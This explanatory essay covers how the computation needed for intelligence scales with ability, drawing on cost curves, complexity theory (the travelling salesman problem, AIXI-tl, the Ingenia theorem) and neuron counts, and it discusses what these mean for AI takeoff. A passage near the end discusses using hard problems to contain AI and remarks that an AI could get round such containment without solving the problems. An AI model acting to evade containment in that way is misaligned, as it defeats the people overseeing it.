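# How the computing cost of intelligence grows with ability, and what it means for AI takeoff

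## What it means for the cost of intelligence to be exponential

The computing cost of intelligence is the amount of computation a system needs to reach a given level of mental ability. Most of the debate about it is about how this amount grows as ability increases. A system twice as able as another might need twice the computation, a hundred times as much, or a million times as much. Each answer leads to a different forecast of when machines will match human thought and how far they will surpass it.

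Suppose an engineer has a computer just big enough to run a working copy of a mouse's brain in real time. One way to estimate how much bigger a computer a human mind needs is to count neurons. Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* puts the house mouse at 71 million and the human at 86 billion, a ratio of about 1,200. That ratio is right for a straight copy if every neuron takes the same computing power to simulate, which may not be true. It is a poor guide to an artificial mind designed differently, for which the factor could be much smaller or could be a million. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing power a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades. At that rate, an engineer on a fixed budget would wait between 17 and 18 years for a factor of 1,200, and 34 years for a factor of a million.

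No animal is more intelligent than humans, so we can't use animals to estimate how much computation a superhuman mind would need. The puzzle in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) is that the gap between a mouse and an average person looks vastly larger than the gap between that person and Einstein. A machine that had progressed from a mouse's level to an average person's would then be almost at Einstein's level, unless the last short stretch takes as much computation as everything before it.

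Bowyer (2017) argues that if cost rises in proportion to intelligence, machines could easily outstrip people once they start to design and build themselves. If it rises exponentially, he argues, the danger becomes negligible, because both machines and people would struggle to find the resources to build smarter machines. He moves rather quickly from the shape of the curve to a conclusion about danger, which also depends a good deal on which cost is rising and how intelligence is measured.

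### Running, training and designing

Running cost is the computation needed to operate a system of a given ability once it exists. For AI models, it is usually called inference compute. Computer scientists count computation in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy was studying running cost when it investigated how many FLOP/s a computer would need to perform the tasks that a human brain performs.

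Training compute is the total computation used to produce a model, so people measure it in FLOP rather than FLOP/s. The Windows on Theory post *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022) describes training compute as quadratic in model size N and lists making it nearly linear as an open challenge. The growth is quadratic because a larger model needs more computation for each piece of text and also more text to learn from. A model ten times larger therefore takes about a hundred times as much compute to train, but only about ten times as much to run on a given sentence.

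Design difficulty is the research effort needed to invent a system of a given ability, and it is more naturally measured in researcher-years than in FLOP. *Why AI may not foom* assigns each possible improvement to an AI a number d, which represents how hard the improvement is to discover and code. If d doubles, an AI of the same intelligence takes twice as long to make the improvement.

These costs are easy to separate. As Gwern points out, an AI could make another AI exactly as able as itself by copying its own files. The copy would need no new design or training, but it would still cost the full amount to run. A simulated mouse brain borrows its design from evolution, so the engineer with the mouse-sized computer mostly faces the cost of running it. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, draws a similar distinction between buying more memory of an existing type, which improves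 almost any system's performance, and engineering a faster type. Yampolskiy counts only the second as a system getting better at improving itself.

When people write that greater intelligence is "difficult", or "exponentially difficult", they usually mean that it is difficult to design, but they often support this with facts about running cost. Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, argues against a sudden runaway in AI by pointing to computational chemistry. The running time of the fastest approximate methods for simulating molecules grows as the square of N, the size of the problem, and he supposes by analogy that "designing intelligence is an N^2 problem". But the chemistry example measures how long a finished program takes to run, not how long chemists needed to invent it, which nobody would expect to depend on the number of atoms in the molecule. Designing intelligence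 could still turn out to be an N^2 problem, but the analogy gives no reason to expect that.

Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, agrees with Naam that creating successively more complex algorithms is exponentially difficult, which is again a claim about design. He adds another worry, mostly about training, that the cycle of improvement would be slow anyway because each candidate for a better AI takes a long time to test and may need a lot of training data.

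### Four cost curves

A cost curve gives the cost of each level of ability. It can describe any of the costs above. Each curve applies to the methods of a particular date, because algorithmic progress later lets people reach the same ability with less computation.

A polynomial computing cost is built from fixed powers of ability, such as n² or n²⁰, where n is the number of units of ability. An exponential cost has n in the exponent, as in 2ⁿ or 10ⁿ, so each added unit of ability multiplies the cost by the same factor. A logarithm undoes an exponential, so the base-10 logarithm of 1,000 is 3 because 10³ is 1,000. In a power law, one quantity varies as a fixed power of another, and the power may be fractional or negative.

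Every curve in the table has a cost of 1 at one unit of ability. On the exponential curve, each further unit multiplies the cost by ten.

| Cost curve | 1 unit | 2 units | 4 units | 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (n) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Square (n²) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 100 |
| Twentieth power (n²⁰) | 1 | about 1 million | about 1 trillion | 10²⁰ |
| Exponential (10ⁿ⁻¹) | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1 billion |

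The table includes the twentieth power because the scaling laws of language models (fitted curves that relate a model's error to its training compute) have exponents that lead to powers of about this size. It requires far more compute there than the exponential does, so "exponential" does not mean "very large", though people often use it that way.

The two curves differ in how much each additional unit multiplies the compute required. On the twentieth-power curve, going from 1 unit to 2 multiplies it by a million, going from 10 to 11 by 6.7, and going from 100 to 101 by only 1.2. On the exponential curve, the factor is always ten, so the exponential eventually overtakes the power curve, here between 30 and 31 units. If each unit only doubled the compute, ten units would require 512 times as much as one, and the crossing would come at about 144 units. It can be very hard to tell which curve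 a set of measurements lies on when they cover only a short stretch.

Multiplying computation by a thousand multiplies ability by a thousand on the linear curve, by about 32 on the square curve and by about 1.4 on the twentieth-power curve. On the exponential curve, it adds three units of ability, whatever the starting level. This pattern is called logarithmic returns, meaning that each equal gain in ability requires computation to grow by the same factor.

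The distinction matters for forecasts because computation has been growing exponentially. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as though they were extra hardware, grows roughly tenfold a year. If that continued, ability would also grow tenfold a year on the linear curve. On the twentieth-power curve it would grow by about 12% a year, doubling every six years. On the exponential curve it would rise by one unit a year. Exponential growth in computation therefore produces exponential growth in ability under any power law, even if slowly, but only linear growth on the exponential curve.

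A straight line keeps rising without limit, however. The term "diminishing returns" covers both totals that grow forever and totals that level off. Yampolskiy gives the example of the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, whose terms shrink towards zero while the total grows past every limit. The total grows like a logarithm, taking about 12,000 terms to pass 10 and about 270 million to pass 20. If each gain is instead half the previous one, the total levels off as it approaches twice the first gain.

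An exponential curve can also be described in two ways. If the computation needed grows exponentially with ability, then adding a fixed amount of computation at each step brings ever smaller gains. Gwern observes that one could just as easily hold the gain fixed and say that each step takes much more computation than the last. Progress then need not slow for an agent that can keep getting more computers, but whether it can depends on the resources available, which can't be read off the curve.

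### The scale of ability

All of this assumes that ability can be measured in units. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) raises a "quibble" with this assumption: whether intelligence grows exponentially depends entirely on the scale used to measure it, since exponential growth is linear on a logarithmic scale.

Changing the scale used to measure ability also changes the shape of the cost curve. If every system in the exponential row of the table gets a new score equal to ten raised to the power of its old score, a system that scored 3 now scores 1,000, and one that scored 4 scores 10,000. The systems keep the same ranking and each uses as much computation as before, but that computation is now exactly proportional to ability. A suitable change of scale can turn any steadily rising cost curve into any other, so the claim that the cost of intelligence is exponential has no content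 until someone specifies the units of ability.

The ratio between the computation needed for a mouse's mind and for a human's stays the same however the intelligence scale is stretched, because it compares only amounts of computation. The choice of scale does matter for a phrase like "twice as intelligent as a human", and for any attempt to extend the curve past the last system that anyone has measured. Walsh assumes that some reasonable scale exists.

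A scale is meaningful when its numbers correspond to something people can count or care about apart from the test itself. In a competitive game, that is the odds of winning. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Elo ratings, the usual scale for chess, are the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. The ratio of two players' strengths on that measure gives the odds of one beating the other. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, and so exponentially in odds, and Ord finds it unclear which describes their progress better.

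Intelligence could also be measured by the percentage of tasks a system completes, but that score stops at 100. Yampolskiy, who measures intelligence by the problems it can solve, notes that a perfect checkers player has no room left to improve. On any capped scale, the last few points will seem to take a lot of computing to gain. Measuring how long a system works between failures removes the cap, so that a rise from 99% of steps correct to 99.9% becomes a tenfold gain. But Ord warns that such a measure can go to infinity merely because a system has become perfectly reliable at one kind of task.

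Research output seems the most useful scale for questions about AI building AI. In a follow-up post that Gwern quotes, Naam uses a spreadsheet model in which intelligence means "ability to do A.I. R&D". But research output is also the hardest of these scales to measure, and not everyone accepts that intelligence is an amount of output. Ord cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines it as the efficiency with which a system acquires new abilities from its data, computation and other inputs. On that definition, cost is already part of what is being measured, and a system that does more by using more computation need not be more intelligent.

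A scale of performance also doesn't measure how much a difference in performance matters. A racehorse that is faster by a fraction of a second wins the prize, and Gwern argues that small advantages in intelligence work the same way wherever agents compete. The computing needed could therefore rise steeply with performance but much more gently with its consequences.

### Takeoff

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and would set off an "intelligence explosion". Hertling describes a hard takeoff as one that takes minutes, days or weeks, though neither he nor Naam expects one. A slow takeoff could last for decades. Knowing that growth is exponential isn't enough to tell which will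 happen. A post on the blog of Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, points out that a savings account at 1% interest also grows exponentially, but too slowly to be called a wealth explosion.

The compute needed for training largely determines when anyone can afford to build the first human-level system. The compute needed to run it determines how many copies can work at once when it arrives. If the chips that trained the system could run a million copies of it, takeoff begins with a hardware overhang, meaning that far more computing power exists than the new AI needs. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* gives overhangs as one reason to care about how much compute it takes to run such systems. Another is that this requirement affects whether governments could monitor and regulate them worldwide.

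After that, the pace depends on design difficulty (how much research each further improvement takes) and on the time needed to train each successor. Running cost also matters, because in the models Ord reviews, the amount of AI labour equals computing power multiplied by software efficiency. If an AI researcher takes half as much computing power to run, the same chips can run twice as many. Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* separates a loop in which AI improves software from loops in which it improves chip technology or chip production. It predicts that the software loop will have the shortest delays, because a new model takes less time than a new factory. How such loops behave when each step is harder than the last depends on how they are modelled.

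How far takeoff goes on a given stock of chips depends on how much compute the more able systems need to run. If these systems are easy to design but take much more compute to run, there would be a great many human-level workers and very few minds far above them. If design is the hard part and running them takes little compute, progress might stall for years at one level, and then a single discovery could put a far more able system on every existing machine.

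## What complexity theory proves about human-level intelligence

Computational complexity theory studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. It can prove results about this growth, whereas the evidence from brains, games and language models consists only of measurements. Several writers have used those proofs to argue that human-level AI would take too much computation to build, or that it would achieve little once built. The theorems are mostly sound, but each one concerns an exactly defined problem, and it's often unclear whether a mind has to solve that problem.

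### The travelling salesman

A salesman wants the shortest round trip that visits each of n cities once. With 5 cities there are 12 possible trips. With 20 there are about 6 × 10¹⁶, and a computer checking a billion trips a second would need almost two years. A faster method, known since 1962, finds the best routes through small groups of cities and extends them to larger groups. It takes about n² × 2ⁿ steps, so each extra city slightly more than doubles the work. At a billion steps a second, it handles 20 cities in under half a second and 30 in about 16 minutes, but 60 would take about 130,000 years.

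Nobody has found a method that solves every map in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of n. Checking a proposed trip is much easier. To confirm that it is shorter than 1,000 kilometres, a computer only has to add up the distances. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP, and the salesman's problem is NP-hard. NP-hard problems that are also in NP are called NP-complete.

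Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, in which case no NP-hard problem has a fast general method. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) describes how researchers found that a wide range of problems were NP-hard, and came to treat NP-hardness as enough to call a problem intractable. That conclusion depends on P and NP being different, which nobody has proved. A few problems have been proved intractable without that assumption. Fischer and Rabin showed in 1974 that the time needed to find proofs in one formal theory of the real numbers grows exponentially, whatever the method.

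NP-hardness is also a statement about the worst case. A method counts as a solution only if it succeeds on every possible map, including the hardest. Real maps are usually easier. Gwern notes that people have solved salesman problems with up to 85,900 cities exactly, though the 1962 method could not feasibly solve one with 60. By 2007, they had also found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest. Mathematicians can establish this without knowing the shortest tour, by calculating a length that no tour could beat and comparing the tour they found with it.

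Settling for an approximate answer doesn't always help, however, and how much it saves depends on the problem. When the distances between cities behave like ordinary ones, so that a detour never shortens a journey, a fast method from 1976 guarantees a tour at most 50% longer than the shortest. But if the "distances" can be any numbers, no fast method can guarantee a tour within even a thousand times the shortest, unless P equals NP.

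The traveling salesman problem also shows that how fast the required computation grows depends heavily on how ability is measured. If ability is the number of cities a solver can handle exactly on any map, the computation required by known methods grows exponentially, and doubling it adds less than one city. If ability is how close a solver gets to the shortest tour on a real map, a modest computer can get within a fraction of a percent, but closing that gap takes an enormous amount of extra computation.

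### Running a mind

Some tasks that minds appear to perform are NP-hard or worse when done exactly. Gwern's examples include inference in Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain facts depend on one another. A Bayesian reasoner revises the probability of each hypothesis according to how well it predicted the evidence. A doctor doing this for 30 conditions, each of which a patient may or may not have, faces more than a billion combinations, and each additional condition doubles that number. Faster methods exist when most of the conditions are largely unrelated, but no known method is fast for every network.

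Planning under uncertainty has a similar problem. The standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which an agent has to act without seeing the full state of the world. The best plan has to cover every sequence of observations the agent might make. If each step can bring any of ten observations, a 20-step plan has to cover 10²⁰ sequences.

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter took this kind of reasoning to its limit with AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, so Hutter defined a limited version, AIXI-tl, which considers only programs up to l bits long and runs each for at most t steps per decision. There are about 2ˡ such programs, so each decision takes about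 t × 2ˡ steps.

The computing time per decision grows exponentially with l, the length in bits of the programs under consideration. If l is 50 and t is 1,000, a computer performing 10¹⁵ steps a second would take about 19 minutes over each decision. If l is 100, it would take 40 billion years, even though 100 bits can store only about twelve characters of text.

Hutter also proved, roughly, that AIXI-tl performs at least as well as any agent within the same limits whose performance can be proved, ignoring some very large constants. Readers argued about what this means in the comments on *Computation complexity of AGI design*, an essay by the pseudonymous author Squark on the forum LessWrong. One commenter called AIXI-tl a brute-force search, which is the best available method only for an agent that knows nothing in advance about the problems it will face. Real agents can know a good deal,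 such as that energy is limited and that others compete for it. Another commenter denied that AIXI-tl was brute force, though its step count looks very much like that of a brute-force search.

Squark described AIXI-tl as matching a human brain only after a slowdown of 2ˡ, where l is the length in bits of a program that emulates the brain. If such a program filled one gigabyte, the slowdown would be a number with more than two billion digits. But someone who already had the program could just run it, which would take only time t per decision. The factor of 2ˡ comes from having to search for a design, and AIXI-tl repeats that search every time it makes a decision. Its enormous running time is therefore little guide to how much computing a finished mind needs.

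Human brains are finished minds in this sense, and they make decisions in seconds. In 2008, the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij made this into a principle, the tractable cognition thesis, which holds that whatever brains compute must be feasible for them to compute. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) uses this requirement to test psychological theories, which quite often imply that people solve an intractable problem. When a theory does, the paper suggests looking for the smallest change that makes the problem tractable, and reconsidering the theory if there isn't one.

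On this view, the hardness of exact Bayesian inference is evidence that people don't perform it in full generality. Assuming that they only approximate it may not solve the problem, as *Bayesian intractability is not an ailment that approximation can cure* (Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, 2011) argues. People presumably manage because the situations they meet have structure that makes inference easier, or because they get by with answers that are often wrong.

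A human brain already runs a human-level mind, so complexity theory gives no reason to think that running one takes more computation than a brain performs. It doesn't establish how much computation that is, or how much more a mind above human level would need. Its theorems describe how the computation needed to solve a fixed problem grows as the cases get larger, and nobody has shown that being more intelligent than a human consists of solving larger cases of any particular problem.

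### Learning from human behaviour

A mind could take little computation to run and still be impossible to learn from examples. Van Rooij and colleagues claim to have proved that this is true of human-level AI. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to train an AI to behave like people. She can collect as many error-free examples as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a human might do in it. She can use any present or future learning method for free, and the AI she is looking for does exist.

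The formal version of her task is called AI-by-Learning. Each situation is a string of n zeros and ones, and in each situation some of the possible behaviours count as human-like. She has to find a program, no longer than a limit K, that picks a human-like behaviour more often than random guessing would. The required margin over chance can shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 over some fixed power of n. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 1% of the time. With n at 100 and a margin of 1/n², Dr. Ingenia's program would have to succeed only 1.01% of the time. The probability that her method finds such a program can be as small as that margin.

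Van Rooij and colleagues also allow every candidate program to be fast to run, so their result would hold even if the tractable cognition thesis is true. The result concerns the compute needed for training rather than for running the trained program.

They call the result the Ingenia theorem and prove it by reduction, showing that a fast method for one problem would give a fast method for another that is already known to be hard. The hard problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives strings, each labeled 0 or 1, and a guarantee that either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to say which is true. Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, even though the two cases are so different.

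Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could give it the examples from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. She would run it many times, test each program on fresh examples, and keep the best one. If a perfect program exists, each run has some chance of finding a better-than-chance program. Even if that chance were only 1 in 10,000, the risk of finding none in 50,000 runs would be less than 1%. If no program beats a coin toss, her programs will do well on fresh examples only by rare flukes, which more testing would expose. She can therefore tell which case she is in from how well her best program does.

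All of this takes polynomial time if the learning method does. Because Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, Dr. Ingenia would then have a fast randomised method for every problem in NP. NP would therefore lie inside BPP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time using random numbers, with a small chance of error. Almost nobody believes that it does. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no fast learning method exists, that human-like AI within the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely", and that the systems people build in the meantime are "decoys". They add that building a mind one capacity at a time wouldn't help, because if engineers could learn each part quickly and fit the parts together quickly, they would have a fast method for the whole.

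The reduction is valid, but it doesn't support the conclusion. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the examples in a Perfect-vs-Chance problem needn't have anything to do with people. They can follow almost any pattern, including ones designed to be unlearnable, such as the output of a cryptographic function. The reduction requires Dr. Ingenia's method to work on all of these. A method that learned human behaviour quickly but failed on cryptographic puzzles couldn't be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. The theorem does show that some easily computed functions are impossible to learn quickly from examples, but computer scientists have known that since the 1980s.

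Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow a grammar. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to a well-known one, assuming that a logic puzzle is hard just because it belongs to a family that contains hard ones. Deciding whether a list of conditions can all be true together is NP-complete in general, but it's easy if each condition mentions only two variables.

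Guerzhoy also shows that the proof, if valid, would rule out learning tasks that computers can already do. Nothing in the mathematics refers to human behaviour, so the same proof would apply to the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by what they show. Learning to label those photographs would then be intractable, but neural networks have been doing it since 2012. Van Rooij and colleagues might not accept this example, since they argue that machine perception resembles human perception only in undemanding tests. Guerzhoy's simpler example is harder to dispute. The proof would also make it intractable to learn to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

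One possible defence is that the examples in the theorem aren't completely arbitrary, because they have to come from a process that a computer could simulate in polynomial time. According to Guerzhoy, both the 2024 paper and van Rooij, in a post on X, treat this restriction as important. He replies that it still allows a great many patterns that no human would ever produce.

Van Rooij and colleagues also present their result as a lower limit on the real difficulty, because they gave Dr. Ingenia better conditions than any real engineer has. But they also made her task harder by requiring her method to work on every pattern, and nobody has shown that the better conditions outweigh this requirement.

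I don't think their appeal to experience helps much either. They say existing AI systems behave as the theorem predicts, because the likeness to humans breaks down under rigorous testing. But the theorem sets the bar only slightly above random guessing. Finding that a language model makes mistakes no human would make doesn't show that it does no better than chance.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is easy to learn, and he thinks any attempt to repair the proof would face serious obstacles. Someone would first have to define human behaviour mathematically, and would also have to account for inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. Networks designed for images learn images quickly because their bias suits images, and a bias that suits human behaviour may or may not exist.

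A more promising repair might start from people's ability to follow complicated algorithms, some of which are hard to work out from their inputs and outputs alone. But people usually need pen and paper to follow them. Learning might become much easier if the training data included the intermediate steps, and leaving them out would make the task rather artificial. A journal version of Guerzhoy's rebuttal appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had also published the original theorem.

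Even a repaired proof wouldn't establish how much compute human-level intelligence takes. The theorem is about what happens as n grows without limit, so it doesn't give the compute needed at any particular n, and human situations have some finite complexity. Training compute could eventually grow faster than every power of n whether human-level training takes 10²⁵ FLOP or 10²⁵⁰.

### Finding a design

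Squark's essay argues that designing a program with general intelligence may itself be an intractable problem, in which case nobody will manage it from scratch.

Squark argues mainly by analogy. A general intelligence could be given any other problem to solve, and mathematics often rules out methods that solve everything. Ideal reasoning like AIXI's takes exponential time, but would become manageable if NP-complete problems could be solved instantly. Squark then treats designing an intelligence as a search for the program that scores highest on a mathematical measure of intelligence, and conjectures that the search gets exponentially harder as the program gets longer.

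Evolution is an obvious problem for this idea because it produced human intelligence with limited resources. Squark answers that evolution was extraordinarily lucky. In an infinite universe, even the least likely event happens somewhere, and only the places where intelligence evolved contain observers (an observer selection effect). If this explanation is right, we can infer very little from evolution's success on Earth about how hard the task was.

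The reasoning is fair, but it only defends the conjecture against an objection. Whether intelligence arises on one habitable planet in ten or one in 10³⁰, anyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it arose. On this simple treatment, observing that it arose here doesn't favour either figure, so evidence that design is hard must come from elsewhere. Squark later called the essay's handling of observer selection "unforgivably oversimplified".

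Other animals provide some evidence, mostly against the idea that intelligence evolved through extraordinary luck. As one commenter noted, octopuses, dolphins and some birds have considerable intelligence, though their lineages separated from ours long ago. A selection effect can explain why our own ancestors were lucky, but not why the ancestors of octopuses were too, because we would be here to ask the question whether or not octopuses were intelligent. Evolution evidently reaches their level of intelligence without such luck, so any very unlikely step would have to come between that level and ours.

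Squark does place the step in roughly that stretch, after a chimpanzee-like ancestor, but this timing is hard to explain. If life had to pass through several very unlikely steps before the Earth became uninhabitable, we would expect them to be spread fairly evenly over its history. It would be a coincidence for one to arrive just as ordinary evolution had brought apes close to human level. To explain the timing, Squark divides intelligence into an "easy" module that evolution could improve steadily and a "hard" one that appeared by luck. Because the division was made to fit the dates, the fit is not independent evidence for it.

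The mathematics also has weak points. Squark measures the difficulty of finding a program partly by its complexity, which is roughly the length of the shortest description that produces it. A commenter objected that random strings have the highest complexity but are easy to produce by tossing coins. The difficulty depends on how rare acceptable programs are and how well a search can detect that it's getting closer. Other commenters pointed out that nobody needs the best program of a given length, and that good approximate answers to NP-hard problems are often easy to find. Squark mostly accepted this, but thought a proof of hardness would still be a reason to expect AI to be difficult.

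Squark also conceded that human-level intelligence could be within reach even if the difficulty grows exponentially. Evolution solved one instance of the problem, at one size, over billions of years and across a planet full of organisms. Even with exponential growth, the computation required may be feasible at that size and become infeasible only at larger ones.

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) considers the same conflict between evolution and intractability. He argues that if producing human-level minds is intractable, anyone who thinks minds are physical must accept either that an exponentially unlikely event occurred or that P equals NP. He finds it easier to doubt the usual view that P does not equal NP. I find it even easier to doubt the intractability claim, because nobody has proved it.

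The essay predicted that the only route to superhuman intelligence would be to reverse engineer the brain. Squark gave proving mathematical theorems and formulating theories of physics as examples of creative work that AI failed at. The first example is out of date. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the long-running blog Computational Complexity, treats AI-created proofs as established and discusses whether they might one day settle P versus NP. Language models aren't quite a counterexample to the essay, because they learn from text that human brains produced. Squark considered copying the brain's structure but not learning from its output, which has needed much less neuroscience.

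### From hard problems to weak machines

A different argument is that human-level AI will exist but won't matter much, for reasons from complexity theory. Naam and the technologist Nathan Myhrvold have both suggested versions of this argument. Gwern reconstructs it in eight steps, roughly as follows.

1. Most of the tasks that an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or harder.
2. Any agent can solve such tasks only when they are small.
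3. The best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger ones than the others can.
4. Solving slightly larger ones brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. So an AI that became the best agent would make little difference.
7. If each AI makes little difference, so do all of them together.
8. So AI will make little difference.

Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but thinks each of the first five premises is questionable or false. I think some of his objections are much stronger than others.

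The strongest objection is to the first step. NP-hardness applies to methods that must be general, exact and reliable in the worst case, and agents in the real world rarely need all three. They can use methods that work well on typical cases or that occasionally fail. They can also change the task, as when someone sticks barcodes to a warehouse floor to help a robot find its way. Gwern cites work by Rintanen from 2012 on software that plans by translating its task into a huge logical formula. Solving such formulas is NP-complete in general, but the software found a plan for an airport scheduling task whose formula had 1.46 million variables and more than 141 million conditions. Chess and Go are also formally hard when generalised to boards of any size, yet machines play both better than people do.

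Gwern replies to the third step that complexity theory ignores constant factors. An agent with better code or special chips can run a thousand times faster than another agent facing the same curve, and he suggests that this could let it handle problems two or ten times as large. That is true of polynomial problems. But if each extra city doubles the work, a thousandfold speed-up adds only ten cities, and a millionfold speed-up adds only twenty. The third step is therefore more or less correct for truly exponential problems. The argument fails mainly because so few tasks require exact solutions to such problems.

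The fourth and fifth steps are about consequences, which complexity theory doesn't address. Gwern's racehorse is one counterexample to the fourth step. Shipping companies are another, because they have profit margins of a few percent and spend much of their money on transport. If a company keeps 2% of its revenue as profit, cutting costs by 1% would raise profits by almost half. Small advantages also accumulate. An investor who earns one percentage point a year more than the market will be about 60% ahead after 50 years. These examples don't prove that small advantages always have large effects, but they show that we can't just assume the effects are small.

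The seventh step leaves out the number of AI workers. A million of them with ordinary human ability would transform an economy, even if they were no better than people at the travelling salesman problem. Gwern also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that if P and NP differ, the limit presumably applies to human brains as well as to computers. To outcompete people, machines would only need better rules of thumb than evolution gave us, not an efficient way to solve NP-hard problems.

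The argument does support a limit on perfection. If P and NP differ, no mind of any size will have a fast method that finds the best plan in every situation, or the exact probabilities in every network of uncertain facts. On some tasks, the computation needed will also rise steeply as answers get closer to the best possible one. These limits count against claims that a superintelligence could work out anything, but they leave plenty of room above human level, because people are far from the best possible answer on most tasks.

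The hardness view still has defenders, including Keith Adams, who was involved in starting the AI laboratory FAIR in 2013. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026), Adams argues that forecasts about superintelligence rest on a word nobody has defined, whereas complexity theory has precise definitions and theorems that apply to every possible program. He thinks any machine intelligence will face hard problems, just as we do. He also proposes using such problems to contain AI, as cryptographers protect a message by ensuring that nobody can read it without solving one.

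He is right that "intelligence" lacks an agreed definition, which makes it hard to make precise claims about how much computing it needs. But his precise term, hardness, describes how the work grows across all the cases of a problem, while the debate is about how well a machine will do on the cases it actually meets. If P equalled NP, computers could solve a vast range of practical problems and could also break most codes. According to the Computational Complexity blog, AI and other advances have already brought most of the benefits that people expected from P equalling NP, while the codes remain unbroken, which fits badly with his picture.

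Codes are hard to break because cryptographers choose problems that are hard in nearly every case and have no structure to exploit. This is a stronger property than NP-hardness, and there is no general reason to expect it of the problems an AI would meet in science, business or war. Even codes protect only against an attacker who tries to solve the problem. Gwern describes how the US National Security Agency gets around them by intercepting computers in the post, stealing keys and exploiting faulty software, none of which involves progress on the mathematics. An AI facing Adams's hard problems could also find ways around them without solving them.

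## Animal brains: neurons, energy and ability

Animal brains provide some figures for how much computation a mind needs, which complexity theory does not. Evolution has produced minds at many levels of ability, and neuroscientists can count the neurons in a brain and measure the energy it uses. Both are rough proxies for the computation needed to run a mind, but ability is harder to measure.

### Counting neurons

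Neurons are packed more densely in some parts of a brain than in others, so counting them in a few slices and scaling up can give badly wrong totals. In 2005, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleague Roberto Lent published a method that avoids this problem, the isotropic fractionator, which turns brain tissue into a liquid that can be mixed evenly. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) used it in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*. They cut the brain into blocks and ground up each block in detergent, which broke the cells open but left their nuclei whole. They shook the liquid until the nuclei had spread evenly, added a dye that makes DNA glow, counted the nuclei in a few tiny samples, and scaled up to get the number of cells in the block. An antibody that sticks to a protein in the nuclei of neurons then showed what fraction of the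 cells were neurons.

*Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) uses this method to get the whole-brain neuron counts behind the human-to-mouse ratio of about 1,200. The cortex, the outer layer that handles much of perception and planning, has about 13 million neurons in a mouse and 16 billion in a human. That ratio is also about 1,200, so counting the whole brain or only the cortex gives about the same result for these two animals.

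The often-quoted figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is uncertain. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) points out that it comes from four brains, all from men aged 50 to 71. With so few, the true average for men could be between 73 and 99 billion. A second group used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84 and got an average of 67 billion, and nobody has explained the gap. Taking the widest range, a human has between about 860 and 1,400 times as many neurons as a mouse. This uncertainty hardly matters when the question is whether human thought takes a thousand or a million times as much computation as a mouse's.

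Apart from its size, the human brain looks like an ordinary primate brain. In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons. Among the non-primates that Herculano-Houzel's group has counted, a brain with ten times as many neurons is about 20 times as heavy. Primate neurons stay much the same size, so a primate brain with ten times as many neurons is only about 13 times as heavy. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain has the mass, the amounts of grey and white matter, and the balance between its main parts expected of a primate with that many neurons. Evolution seems to have reached human-level intelligence mostly by adding more of the same parts, not by producing a more efficient kind of brain.

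### Energy

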